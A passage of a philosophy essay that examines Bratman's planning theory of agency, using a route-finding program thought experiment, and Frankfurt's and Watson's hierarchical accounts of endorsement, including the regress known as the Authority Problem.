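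One difficulty is that reconsidering a plan will sometimes lead to a better choice. If Nadia's reason for sticking to plans is that doing so generally leads to better results, why should she stick to this one when she can see that it won't? The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of "rule-worship" for following useful rules even when breaking them would do more good, and a planner seems open to the same criticism. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, replied that people often fail to reconsider out of habit, without deliberating about it, and that in such cases we can assess the habit by its consequences. He later decided that this reply was not enough and added that people have the end of governing themselves, both at a time and over time, which the norms help them to achieve.

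Millgram, in a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman's 2018 collection, doubts that this end is so widespread, since people long for overwhelming passions, have children, and rearrange lunch by telephone at the last minute. A battalion commander carrying out someone else's orders must also plan coherently, and if he doesn't, he seems to go wrong in the same way as a person who plans her own life incoherently. If Millgram is right about the commander, planning well does not depend on governing oneself, and someone can have planning agency without personal autonomy.

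### Building a planner from a simpler creature

Bratman often explains planning by "creature construction", a method he took from a 1974 address by the philosopher Paul Grice. The theorist imagines a creature with few psychological resources, asks what it would have trouble doing, and adds a resource that would help.

The first creature has beliefs and desires, and does whatever it most desires at the moment. It can find food and keep away from dogs. But if it needs to meet another creature at the river tomorrow, the other creature can't count on it to come, because its strongest desire may be different by then. For the same reason, it can't base today's decisions on the assumption that it will go. Bratman then makes it a planner by giving it states that settle what it will do later, resist reconsideration and prompt it to look for ways to do it. At later stages he adds further attitudes,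 including policies about which of its desires to treat as reasons, to construct a creature that governs itself.

The first creature already acts. Bratman writes in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that not all goal-directed agents are planning agents, and Millgram reports in a review that Bratman wants to leave room for agents who don't plan. So Bratman does not hold that agency in general consists in being a planner.

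It is less clear whether he has also conceded that planning presupposes agency. The order of construction in Grice's method shows at most that a creature could act before it could plan. A creature that planned before it could act might still be possible.

Bratman's description of plans brings him closer to the concession, because he says that plans guide action, among other things. If we can't say what a plan is without saying this, we need to understand acting before we can understand planning. This would be a problem if Bratman had to explain acting by means of plans, but he can take his account of acting from elsewhere. If the standard theory of action is right, beliefs and desires cause the first creature's movements in the right way, and we can say so without also mentioning an agent. Bratman can make the concession and still explain full-blown agency by planning, since the creature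 may have been a simple kind of agent all along and have become our kind partly by acquiring plans.

### Acting without a plan

Ally raises a problem for Bratman with two cases in which people seem to act intentionally but have no time to plan. In the first, someone throws you a ball without warning and you catch it. In the second, Oscar Wilde has boasted that he can make a pun on any subject. Somebody suggests the queen, and Wilde answers at once that the queen is no subject.

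Bratman gave two answers in 1987, but said he was not sure they covered every case. The first is that many spontaneous actions are neither intentional nor unintentional, although they are purposive and under the person's voluntary control. The second is that when a spontaneous action is intentional, the person may be carrying out a long-standing general intention, such as to protect himself from flying objects.

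Ally objects that the first answer would make intentional action an exception, since so much of what we do is routine. Against the second, Ally argues that an action carried out under a standing policy isn't really spontaneous, and that it makes no sense to credit Wilde with an intention of this kind. Wilde may not be the best example, because his boast suggests that he did have a general intention to pun on whatever came up. Everyday conversation, which Ally also mentions, is a more persuasive example, because people answer questions and change the subject without any policy for doing so.

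In his first answer, Bratman concedes a good deal to anyone who thinks agency doesn't require planning. If catching the ball is purposive and under your control, it is hard to deny that you did it, even if we don't call it intentional. The answer also fits poorly with the standard conception of action, on which every action is intentional under some description.

The person who catches the ball can still plan, so he is not an example of an agent without the capacity to plan. The same is true of someone acting from habit. A person who does the washing every Sunday gathers the clothes and walks to the machine without working out how, but she could work out what to do if the machine broke.

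Animals are better evidence that agency doesn't require planning. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, by Stephen Butterfill, distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. When a cat turns to follow a pigeon, the turn is reasonable given what the cat wants, but the cat need not take it to be reasonable or have settled anything in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe among those who go further and think that an agent can start an action for no reason and without any prior intention. On their view, agency doesn't require even a desire. The argument against planning as a requirement doesn't depend on accepting this, since the cat has desires and acts on them.

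### A route-finder

Suppose a computer program receives two paths between two towns, with a cost for each stretch of road. The northern path has three stretches, costing 4, 3 and 6. The southern path has two, costing 5 and 9. The program adds the costs, compares 13 with 14, and prints the northern path.

The printout is a plan in one ordinary sense, a list of steps for getting from one town to the other. The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram used the word in much this way in 1960. Ally reports that they defined a plan as a hierarchy of instructions that can control the order of a sequence of operations, and thought it essentially the same as a computer program.

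But the route-finder doesn't go anywhere, or try to. It has no desire to reach the second town, and it would print the same northern path if both towns were imaginary. If its printing counts as an action, so does a shop till's printing of a receipt. So planning seems possible without an agent.

Bratman can reasonably reply that printing a route isn't planning in his sense. *Evaluative Cognition*, by the philosopher John Pollock, divides practical thinking into five parts: evaluating the world, adopting goals, constructing plans, adopting plans and carrying them out. The route-finder only constructs a plan. We can call constructing a plan "plan computation", and use "commitment" for the state of someone who has adopted a plan and not yet abandoned or completed it.

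The route-finder lacks commitment in every respect that matters for Nadia. If a user enters a third path costing 12, the program prints that path, and its earlier result does nothing to prevent the change because the program hasn't stored it. Nor does the program rule out other journeys at the same hour or work out where to stop for fuel.

A tie shows the same thing. In an example of Bratman's that Millgram retells, a driver going from Palo Alto to San Francisco can take either Highway 101 or Highway 280, and her values may not favour one over the other, so she has to pick. Once she has picked 280, she watches for the turn onto it and stops thinking about 101. If the route-finder's two totals had been equal, a rule in its code would have determined which path it printed, and the program would have done nothing further with that choice.

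A person can also be committed to an end without having worked out any steps towards it. Ally describes somebody who intends to talk a cousin out of joining the army but doesn't yet know whether to do it over lunch or a drink, or how to bring up the subject. The route-finder example therefore shows that computing plans isn't enough for agency, but it leaves open whether there could be commitment without an agent.

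### Describing commitment by its function

Engineers could extend the program so that it stores its chosen route and recalculates only if the cost rises by more than a fifth. It could also reject later requests that conflict with the route, work out where to refuel, and steer a van along the road. Would it then be committed to going north?

Bratman's approach gives some reason to say yes. In *Planning Agency, Autonomous Agency* (2009), he calls an explanation of action "nonhomuncular" if the functioning of the agent's attitudes fully explains the action. Such an explanation mentions the agent only because the attitudes are hers, and it does not need a little person in her head directing her actions. If commitment is only a state that settles, resists, filters and guides, then whatever has such a state is committed. Bratman could still require more than the van has, because on his theory plans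 work together with beliefs and desires, and it is debatable whether a stored cost table amounts to a belief.

Others think that no list of functions is enough. Ally, adapting an idea of Christine Korsgaard's, holds that intending to do something means committing oneself to doing it in all relevantly similar circumstances, unless there is a good reason not to. According to Bratman (2008), Margaret Gilbert treats the joint commitment of people who act together as a basic idea that can't be reduced to anything else, and models it on an individual's commitment. If an individual's commitment is also basic, the description of the van leaves out the most important fact, that somebody has bound herself to a course of action.

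The functional description explains well how Nadia's commitment lasts from Monday to Friday. She neither renews her decision every morning nor reopens the question, and Bratman's point about habit suggests that not reopening it needn't be something she does at all. The moment of deciding is harder to explain, since making up one's mind looks like an action. A defender can say that deciding is passing from an unsettled state to a settled one as a result of weighing the options, with no further act of settling required. A critic who finds this inadequate needs to say what it leaves out, rather than repeat that somebody must do the deciding.

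The critic might answer that it leaves out irrationality. If Nadia still intends to lecture on Friday but never decides how to travel, we can criticise her for it, whereas a van that stores a destination and never computes a route is merely faulty. Bratman could reply that this criticism concerns her reasons for obeying the norms of planning, which come from her end of governing herself, and not what a plan is. Yet on Millgram's reading, Bratman thinks that understanding plans requires seeing that these norms are constitutive of them. In that case a state counts as a plan partly because someone would be irrational to violate those norms, and it is hard to explain what that means without mentioning an agent. This seems to be the best argument that commitment presupposes an agent. Its weakness is that philosophers disagree about whether rationality is anything more than a mind working as it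 should.

Even if the van is committed, it may not show that something can plan without being an agent. It steers itself towards a destination and corrects its course, so anyone who says it has plans will probably also say it acts. If the engineers disconnected the steering, only a scheduler would remain, keeping, filtering and filling in routes that nothing would ever follow. Bratman distinguishes a reasoning-centred side of commitment, which covers what a planner thinks about before she acts, from a volitional side, which is the control of conduct. The scheduler has at most the reasoning-centred side, whereas a planner, on his definition, also controls its own conduct and so is plausibly always an agent. This leaves open whether it can plan because it is an agent, or whether the same functions make it both.

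### Whether planning explains intention

The first of Ally's two further objections is that Bratman's theory is uninformative. Bratman says that intentions are the building blocks of plans, and also that plans are "intentions writ large". But someone who says she has plans for the evening just means that she intends to do something. Bratman tries to distinguish plans by saying that they are partial and hierarchical, but Ally points out that ordinary intentions are too. Nadia's intention to lecture left the travel open, and it came to include her intention to catch the 8.15. Ally concludes that explaining intentions in terms of plans is circular.

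Bratman can accept that plans and intentions are the same thing, as Millgram does when setting out the theory. The theory is informative because it describes what these states do, and Bratman could describe that using an invented word in place of both "plan" and "intention".

Ally's other objection, that many intentions don't do these things, is therefore more serious. A waiter asks whether you want to eat in or take away, and you decide to eat in. David Velleman has a similar example in which you hesitate over a plate of cookies before deciding. In both cases you form an intention without going on to reason about means or coordinating anything. Bratman might say that his theory concerns intentions for the future. Ally answers that every intention concerns the future, even if only the next second, and that a single intention can cover both now and later, as when you intend to work on a thesis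 for four hours starting immediately.

A better reply is that the functions are dispositions, which an intention can have without ever exercising them, as a glass can be fragile without ever being dropped. The customer who has decided to eat in would look for another table if someone took his, and would refuse if a friend asked him to come outside at once. The reply works less well for another of Ally's examples, the intention to stick one's tongue between one's teeth in five seconds, because it leaves hardly anything to fill in or rule out. Bratman may have to treat such intentions as a limiting case. That would weaken his claim to have explained intention in general, but his account of planning agency would still stand.

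Ally also denies that intentions have any special power over conduct, since a craving for cake can guide a hand to the plate just as well. Ally argues that how long an intention lasts depends on the person's character and the strength of the needs behind it, and cites the psychologist Kurt Lewin's work on interrupted activities, in which people's urge to resume depended on their attitude to the activity. But an intention also rules out conflicting plans, which a craving doesn't do. And an intention can still control later conduct even if its strength comes from the person's character and needs.

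Bratman's view of belief causes him more trouble. He allows that a man who knows he is absent-minded can intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home without believing that he will. Ally asks us to imagine someone telling us that she intends to give a party but does not believe she will. Few people would keep the evening free. Bratman can say that an intention gives others reason to expect the action only in normal cases, but then it is the normal cases, in which people do believe they will act, that explain how plans help them coordinate.

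### When no plan applies

In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) argues that planning can be at most half of human agency. Bratman calls the paper a deep challenge. Plans suit people while their surroundings stay fairly stable, but people pass through very different jobs and social roles, and a plan can't provide for what nobody foresaw.

Millgram's main example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. His policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours and to keep politics out of decisions about his career. He then loses his post and has to wear a star. His supervisor tells him that things will improve, and the rumours about people who have been "resettled" are outlandish. Under every one of these policies he should stay, but he ought to drop them all and flee. If he does, Millgram says, he is thinking for himself, even though no plan of his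 has guided him.

Millgram argues that people can't always recognise an emergency as one, so a policy such as stopping to think in an emergency might not have saved him. And even if each situation has some suitable policy, there may be no single policy that suits them all.

Bratman allows people to revise their policies, so he could reply that the professor can give up each one in light of others that he keeps for the time being. He might also say that if the professor has always planned to keep his family safe, his flight carries out that plan and he has dropped only policies lower in the hierarchy, much as the law student changed courses. This is plausible for the professor, but less so for someone who gives up philosophy for reasons that none of his policies covered and who no longer cares about what he used to want. Bratman's safest reply, which Millgram acknowledges, is that he offers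 a model of self-governed agency and does not claim that there are no other forms.

The professor's flight is plainly an action, so even a practised planner can act well when his plans no longer guide him. Millgram says that such a person has to rely on himself rather than on his policies, but rejects the idea of a self hidden behind a person's psychology. Millgram suggests instead that people are receptive to signals such as boredom, frustration and disappointment, from which they learn that things are going badly by standards they haven't yet formulated. Millgram admits to having no worked-out account of this.

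Millgram also questions Bratman's claim that certain long-standing policies speak for a person because they help hold her life together, since a book's cover holds the book together without expressing its content. A related objection is that the theory is circular. Bratman requires that a person be satisfied with such a policy, meaning that it does not conflict with her other policies of the same kind. But children copy their policies from parents, television and friends, and there is no reason to expect these policies to agree. If a child sorts them out for herself, the theory seems to assume that she already has her own point of view, which is what it was supposed to explain. If children don't sort them out, hardly anybody will meet the requirement.

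Bratman could answer that the sorting needn't express any point of view with special authority. A child who gets into trouble by following one policy, and gets what she wants by following another, will gradually lose the first. She has to act to learn this, but she doesn't have to govern herself, and the first of Bratman's creatures could do the same. This reply avoids the circle by relying on an agent that acts before it has any policies, so it isn't available to someone who thinks that planning is what makes something an agent.

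## Hierarchical endorsement in Frankfurt's account of persons

A plan concerns what to do, but people also have attitudes towards the desires that move them, as when a man eats a second pudding and wishes he didn't want it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) bases an account of persons on these attitudes. He first objects that P. F. Strawson and others had used "person" for anything with both a body and states of consciousness, which would include dogs. Frankfurt thought persons differ from other creatures with minds in the structure of their wills. Since this doesn't depend on species, an animal could in principle be a person, and some human beings might not be.

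### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. Frankfurt uses "want" broadly, so that someone can want a thing without feeling anything about it, without knowing that he wants it, or while wanting something else much more. Many first-order desires therefore never lead to action. A person's will, in Frankfurt's sense, is the desire that moves him all the way to action, or would if he acted. This desire may differ from what he intends. If a man firmly intends to work this evening but goes to the pub because his desire for company is stronger, his will is the desire for company.

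A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what it was like to want the drug. He wants to feel a desire for the drug, which he may not have yet, but he doesn't want to take it and may arrange things so that he can't. So he wants to have the desire without wanting it to be his will.

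By contrast, a man might want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. He must already want to concentrate, since otherwise he would have no such desire to favour. Frankfurt admits an odd exception, an admirer who wants to be moved by whatever moves his hero, without knowing what that is. Frankfurt calls wanting a desire to be one's will a second-order volition, and holds that having such volitions is essential to being a person. They are only preferences, and needn't be moral or carefully considered. Acting in line with them needn't involve a struggle either, because some people who want to be kind are naturally kind.

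### Three addicts

Frankfurt imagines three men with the same physical addiction, none of whom can resist the drug.

| | First-order desires | Second-order volition | Desire that moves him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | To take the drug, and to refrain | That the desire to refrain be his will | To take the drug |
| Willing addict | To take the drug | That the desire to take the drug be his will | To take the drug |
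| Wanton addict | To take the drug, and perhaps also to refrain | None | To take the drug |

The same desire moves all three men, so they must differ in how they relate to it. Frankfurt explains this difference through freedom of the will, which he models on freedom of action. Freedom of action is roughly the freedom to do what one wants, and freedom of the will is the freedom to have the will one wants.

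The unwilling addict lacks freedom of the will. He hates his addiction and tries everything he can to beat it, but he ends up with a will he doesn't want. The desire to take the drug and the desire to refrain are both his. But by wanting the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him to act, he identifies himself with it and withdraws from the other. This explains, for Frankfurt, the addict's puzzling remark that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own.

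The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving faded he would try to revive it. His will isn't free either, because he would have the same will whether he wanted it or not. Yet Frankfurt says the addict takes the drug freely and of his own free will. The craving moves him because he is addicted, but also because he wants it to, so he may be morally responsible for taking the drug.

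The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. He may be clever and think hard about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it. Even if he also has some desire to refrain, and so will be partly dissatisfied whatever he does, he has no preference about which desire he acts on. Frankfurt says he lacks free will only "by default", because there is no will that he wants to have.

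### What Frankfurt set out to explain

Frankfurt thinks a theory of free will should make clear why anyone would want a free will and why we don't think animals have one. He complains that Roderick Chisholm's theory does neither. Chisholm held that in a free action the agent causes something to happen in his brain and nothing causes him to do so. Frankfurt replies that nothing Chisholm says rules out a rabbit performing the same miracle when it moves its leg. Frankfurt never doubts that the rabbit moves its leg, though he hesitates to grant it free will.

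The paper also bears on moral responsibility. Greenspan reads its treatment of free will as the complement to Frankfurt's 1969 argument against the principle that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise. In one of the 1969 cases, Black can tell what Jones is about to decide and will force a different decision on him if Black doesn't like it. Jones, who knows nothing of this, decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones seems responsible although he had no alternative. The willing addict's craving plays a part similar to Black's, since it would have moved the addict even if he had not wanted it to.

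Frankfurt's account of persons is not meant to explain what distinguishes an action from a mere happening, and his wording suggests that he took that distinction for granted. He defines wantons as agents who lack second-order volitions, and he writes of what happens "when a wanton acts". He also says that the unwilling addict, whichever desire wins, does something he himself wants to do, and does it because he wants to. So in 1971 Frankfurt accepted that a creature without second-order volitions can act, and that a person can act against his own second-order volitions.

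### How the hierarchy became an account of agency

Many later writers nevertheless read the hierarchy as an account of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* calls it a "hierarchical account of human agency" and distinguishes it from Frankfurt's later point, from 1978, about how agents guide their movements.

The 1971 paper gives some support for this. Frankfurt calls the unwilling addict a helpless bystander to the forces that move him. He also describes someone whose second-order desires conflict so badly that he cannot side with any of his first-order desires. This person's will may then operate "without his participation". If we take these phrases literally, the addict only watches his arm move and has no part in moving it.

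Baril makes the fullest case for the agency reading in a doctoral thesis, *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control* (2020). Baril accepts that the texts also support the usual readings, on which Frankfurt is explaining free agency or autonomy, but thinks that Frankfurt's theory is clearer and more convincing as a theory of agency. Some of the evidence comes from a 1975 paper, where Frankfurt says, without mentioning freedom, that a person is active in what he does when it results from his identifying himself with the desire that moves him.

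Baril also appeals to Frankfurt's debate with Chisholm, an agent-causal theorist who thought that every bodily action involves an act of will. On Baril's reading, Frankfurt avoids agent-causation by giving a second-order volition the role that Chisholm gives the agent. Deciding then means having one's will shaped by what one wants it to be, and a person who acts always decides in this sense.

Baril also argues that the agency reading helps Frankfurt answer critics who say he counts too many actions as free. A prisoner pacing his cell may have exactly the will he wants, and so may someone whose desires a manipulator has implanted. It would be odd if a theory of freedom implied that neither was unfree in any way. A theory of agency avoids this problem, since both are obviously acting.

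But the agency reading creates a new difficulty with the unwilling addict. He is plausibly unfree, but it is much less plausible that he isn't acting, since an addict usually has to adapt what he does to get the drug. Although the agency reading fits the manipulated man better, this difficulty makes it hard to count as a clear gain.

Baril recognises that the wanton is a further obstacle. If acting requires a second-order volition, a wanton can't act, but Frankfurt says that it can. Baril responds by distinguishing two grades of agency. Wantons act in response to their first-order desires, and only the actions of persons require a decision. This is consistent with Frankfurt's text, but it leaves only a claim about how persons act and gives up any claim that agency in general consists in hierarchical endorsement.

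David Velleman made a similar claim in his 1992 paper *What Happens When Someone Acts?*. According to Jennifer Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation*, Velleman thinks the standard theory is adequate for an addict who injects heroin against her better judgement, people too depressed or tired to be properly motivated, and someone who says afterwards that it was her resentment speaking. But he thinks the theory needs an addition to cover what he calls "agency par excellence", in which the agent takes a full part. Hornsby would rather discard the theory than add to it, and remarks that no single state of mind corresponds to agency par excellence.

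Velleman's phrase suggests that there are lesser kinds of agency too. But according to Hornsby, he also holds that the alienated cases fall short of genuine agency. That claim is stronger and harder to accept, since a tired man who washes the dishes half-heartedly has still washed them.

Frankfurt's definitions also bear on whether endorsement presupposes an agent. He defines the will as the desire that moves someone to act, and a second-order volition as a desire about the will, so understanding either requires knowing what acting is. As with planning, a defender can take the account of acting from the standard theory. A second-order volition would then be a desire for another desire to cause movements in the right way. But then endorsement can explain only what is special about the actions of persons.

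### Watson's alternative

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) starts from the familiar idea that people are free to the extent that they can get what they want. This seems to make every intentional action free, since whoever does something intentionally was able to do it. A kleptomaniac would then steal as freely as anyone else. Watson's solution is that "what he most wants" can mean either what the agent desires most strongly or what the agent values most.

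A person can want something and see no value in it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, yet see nothing good about doing so. His case differs from that of a celibate who thinks sex is good but gives it up for a greater good. Valuing differs from merely desiring in where the want comes from. A person can want to eat because she is hungry or because she judges that she needs the nourishment, and only the second want comes from her judgement of what is good.

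Watson calls the considerations that produce a person's judgements about what to do, all things considered, his valuational system. The considerations that move him to act are his motivational system. The two must overlap a good deal, because if an alleged value never inclined someone to act, we would doubt that he held it. But they don't always match, so a person may intentionally do something he doesn't think worth doing. The kleptomaniac's desire to steal is more or less independent of his values, which is why his theft is unfree.

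On this view a person's standpoint consists of his values. Watson doubts that a desire gains any special authority by being about another desire, and also thinks that Frankfurt has the order of deliberation wrong. A woman wondering whether to visit her sick uncle usually thinks about the uncle, the journey and her work, and doesn't begin by choosing which of her desires should move her. If she concludes that she ought to go, the same considerations give her a reason to want to be moved by her desire to go, so her second-order volition results from her judgement about the visit.

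Frankfurt and Watson could disagree about the willing addict. Frankfurt asks only whether the addict wants the craving to move him, while Watson would ask whether he thinks taking the drug is worth doing. An addict might be delighted with his craving and still admit, when calm, that it was ruining a life he valued.

The wording of Watson's account suggests that it begins with an agent who does the valuing. Watson says that a person's values are the principles and ends that he would articulate, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good life, and that he is willing to defend. Articulating and defending are things people do. A supporter of Watson's account can answer that articulating and defending are how we find out what someone values, and that a person can hold friendship dear without any act of valuing.

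Two other parts of Watson's account are harder to separate from agency. Watson says that to value something is partly to want it, and that to want it is to be disposed to try to get it. Trying is either acting or something very close to it. A valuational system also produces judgements about "the thing for me to do", which make little sense for a being that can't do anything. So values, as Watson describes them, seem to belong to something that can already act. This is no objection to his project, because he wants to distinguish free action from intentional action and can take intentional action as given. But anyone who used values to explain agency itself would first have to describe trying without mentioning an agent, perhaps as a state that causes movements towards a thing and corrects them when they miss.

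One remark of Watson's does seem to tie agency itself to having values. He says that a person can reject some of his values only from the standpoint of others, and that someone who dissociated himself from all normative judgements would lose his identity as an agent. By "agent" he more likely means the kind of agent who can be free or unfree, since free agency is the subject of the essay and only a being that had values could lose an identity of that sort. If he means "agent" in the widest sense, the remark implies that no creature without values is an agent.

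### Young children and animals

Frankfurt counts all very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons. Watson says that animals, as we normally think of them, have no valuational system, only appetite and perhaps passion. If these creatures act, neither second-order volitions nor values are necessary for agency.

Suppose an eighteen-month-old sees a biscuit on a low table. She walks round a chair to get to it, finds that she can't reach, and tugs at the tablecloth. She wants the biscuit and has no opinion about whether that desire should be the one that moves her. It is hard to describe this except as something she does. Unlike an adult who grabs a biscuit without thinking, she can't yet ask herself whether she wants to be so greedy, and the fact that she will learn to doesn't mean she has the ability now.

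*Agents and Their Actions* points out that everyday talk of agency covers both oxygen, which rusts iron, and beavers, which build dams, so ordinary language alone doesn't settle the matter. But the child, unlike oxygen, changes what she is doing when it isn't working.

The child has no objection to her desire, but having no objection isn't an attitude, so it doesn't amount to even minimal endorsement. Someone who thinks that agency consists in endorsement might say that it does, but then a cat and the wanton addict would also endorse their desires, since they have no objection to them either. Frankfurt introduced the wanton to illustrate the lack of endorsement.

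Frankfurt may also have been wrong about some animals. He says only that no other animal appears able to evaluate its own desires, and he cites no experiments. If apes turned out to form second-order volitions, he would have to count them as persons. The argument would still hold, since it requires only one kind of agent that lacks the capacity, such as the child.

Cases of endorsement without an agent are harder to find. Frankfurt observes that someone who has lost his freedom of action without knowing it can form desires about his will as freely as before. In an extreme case, a woman becomes completely paralysed in her sleep and wakes wanting her desire to get up to overcome her desire to stay in bed. She has a second-order volition but can't move. She can still do a sum in her head or decide to ring her sister, though, and if these count as actions, she is still an agent. A clear case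 would need a being that had desires about its desires but couldn't do even these things. If Watson is right that wanting something involves being disposed to try to get it, it is doubtful that such a being would have desires at all.

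## Why an endorsing attitude would speak for the agent

A smoker may want a cigarette but also want that desire not to move her to act. On Frankfurt's account, this second-order volition identifies her with her desire to refrain. But the volition is also a desire. If having the craving isn't enough to make it her own position, why would having a desire about the craving be enough? Philosophers therefore ask what gives a higher-order attitude the authority to "speak for" the agent, that is, to represent her own position rather than merely occur in her mind.

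Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which of his first-order desires moves him. Watson asks whether someone could also be a wanton about her second-order volitions. The smoker might also wish to smoke as recklessly as her friends do, and not care which of the two wishes prevails. Watson concludes that second-order desires only add to the number of competing desires. Adding another level doesn't help, since she may be indifferent there too.

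A higher-order attitude may even have less claim to represent a person than the desires it is about. In *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a 1988 survey of theories of autonomy, Christman retells an example from Marilyn Friedman. A woman was brought up with oppressive principles about her role in the house. She hates doing the dishes but makes herself do them out of regard for that role. Her resentment seems to reflect who she is better than her principles do. Watson describes a similar case, in which a man was brought up to think that divorce is always wrong. He is still averse to divorce after he stops seeing any justification for staying married, and he may still call it wicked without judging that it is.

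### The Authority Problem

The philosopher Alec Hinshelwood turned Watson's objection into a dilemma he calls the Authority Problem. He begins with a man who had a strict religious upbringing and joined an order that encouraged its members to whip themselves when they had sexual thoughts. The man later loses his faith, leaves the order and no longer sees anything wrong with erotic desire, but he still wants to hurt himself whenever he feels it. He keeps the urge away by working through hard mathematical problems in his head and by not looking at attractive people in the street. He might scratch himself a little to prevent something worse. He treats the urge, like a bad knee, as a fact about himself that he has to plan around.

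This man is alienated from his desire to punish himself. We can add that the monastery also taught him to want that desire to win, and that this second-order volition has survived too. He now has another second-order volition, that the desire should lose. We can't tell from the hierarchy alone which of these volitions is really his, and he may find the old one as foreign as the desire it favours.

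The Authority Problem applies to any theory on which identifying with a desire consists in having a higher-order attitude in favour of it. If we call that an endorsing attitude, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person identifies with a desire only if she has an endorsing attitude towards it that speaks for her.
2. She could be alienated from any endorsing attitude.
3. Either an endorsing attitude speaks for her only if she identifies with it, or it can speak for her without her identifying with it.
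4. If she has to identify with it, then by premise 1 she needs another endorsing attitude in favour of it, and another in favour of that one, without end. She would then never identify with anything.
5. If she doesn't have to identify with it, the theory hasn't explained why a first-order desire needs endorsement in order to speak for her when the endorsing attitude does not.
6. So either nobody ever identifies with a desire, or the authority of the endorsing attitude is arbitrary.

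In this regress, each attitude has authority only if the next one does, so the series never explains why any of them has it. This is a problem even though people can have infinitely many dispositions at once. For example, anyone who understands counting is disposed to agree that 3 is greater than 2, that 4 is greater than 3, and so on.

The charge of arbitrariness is only a request for an explanation. A signature makes a contract binding without needing a signature of its own. This isn't arbitrary, because the practice of signing explains how the signature differs from the text above it. A hierarchical theorist needs a comparable fact to explain how endorsing attitudes differ from the agent's other attitudes. The theorist could instead deny that a person could be alienated from every endorsing attitude, and Velleman looks for a motive that no agent could disown.

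### Decisive commitment

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He wrote that although only common sense and "a saving fatigue" prevent a person from forming desires of higher and higher orders, she can end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily. If she commits herself decisively to a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, because she has decided that no questions about them remain.

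Watson called this reply lame unless it amounts to conceding his point. If a decisive commitment is only a refusal to form desires of a still higher order, it is arbitrary. If the commitment gives the desire its authority, the hierarchy is not the source of that authority, and the smoker could commit herself to giving up cigarettes without forming any attitude towards her desires.

Frankfurt tried again in 1987, saying that a commitment is decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind. Someone who has added up a bill twice and got the same total can sensibly stop, even though she might have made the same mistake both times. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Frankfurt thought stopping there was hardly arbitrary, since all deliberation carries a risk of error.

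This stops the regress. Whether it also explains the commitment's authority depends on what the person has been asking. If the smoker has been asking whether smoking is worth the harm, her judgement about smoking gives her commitment its authority, which is close to Watson's own view. If she has only been asking which of her desires she would like to win, her confidence shows that her preference is settled. A settled preference can still lack authority, as the monk's training shows, since he presumably had no reservations about it either at the height of his faith.

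Christman objects that a hypnotist could implant a decisive commitment and instruct the victim to keep it even after learning about the hypnosis. The victim would have no reservations, but he would hardly be autonomous. This is a good objection to decisive commitment as an account of autonomy, but it may not refute decisive commitment as an account of identification. Frankfurt held that the causes of a higher-order desire don't matter, so he could say that the victim identifies with the implanted desire.

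It is also unclear what a decisive commitment is. Frankfurt describes a person who makes up his mind as seeking to overcome an inner division and "to make himself into an integrated whole", which sounds like something the person does. Taylor, in *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive*, argues that accounts of autonomy face a regress if they require the agent to sanction what she does, because sanctioning is itself an action and seems to need sanctioning in turn. Accounts that drop this requirement have a different problem, which Taylor calls incompleteness. Frankfurt can avoid the regress by treating a decision as a change from an unsettled state of mind to a settled one, but he still has to explain why the settled state speaks for the person.

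Other critics doubt that a person needs to be undivided. Edwina Barvosa-Carter argues that ambivalence is unavoidable in many decisions, especially for people of mixed race who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. Such a person may act on one loyalty without withdrawing from the other, and it would be odd to conclude that neither loyalty speaks for her.

### Satisfaction

Frankfurt later gave up the idea that a special act ends the series. He held instead that a person identifies with a desire if she has a higher-order desire in favour of it and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied consists in her mind as a whole having no tendency to change its condition, so it doesn't require her to adopt any attitude or do anything.

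The regress doesn't arise here, because satisfaction isn't a further attitude that would need endorsing. But it isn't obvious why the lack of a tendency to change should give an attitude authority. Bratman pointed out that a person might have no such tendency because she is exhausted or depressed. If the former monk became so tired that he stopped resisting his old training, he would satisfy Frankfurt's condition, but we would be more inclined to say he had given up than that he had made the training his own. Frankfurt added that satisfaction must be neither deliberately contrived nor "wantonly unselfconscious", but it is hard to see what this requires if satisfaction is only the absence of a tendency to change.

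*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* is more sympathetic to Frankfurt. It argues that critics who say his account lacks normative foundations have often overlooked his aim, which was to explain how a person can avoid being passive in the way she cares about things. That gives Frankfurt an answer to people who think he should have said which desires are good. It doesn't obviously help with the exhausted monk, who is passive about his own attitudes yet seems satisfied with them.

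Satisfaction may also make the hierarchy unnecessary. If a second-order desire can speak for the smoker just because she is satisfied with it, it is unclear why a first-order desire can't do so for the same reason. For example, she may never have thought about her desire to see her sister at the weekend, and may have no tendency to change it. In later work, Frankfurt himself called identification with the contents of one's mind "simply the default condition".

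Hinshelwood develops this remark into a view that he thinks avoids the Authority Problem. On this view, we may presume that a person identifies with her desires unless something alienates her from them, and higher-order attitudes are needed only to explain alienation. In the ordinary case, no endorsing attitude has to speak for her, so there is no need to explain where its authority comes from. According to Quante (2013) in *Autonomous by Default*, Christman also moved in this direction when he proposed replacing the condition that a person identifies with her motives with the condition that she isn't alienated from them. Quante criticises that replacement.

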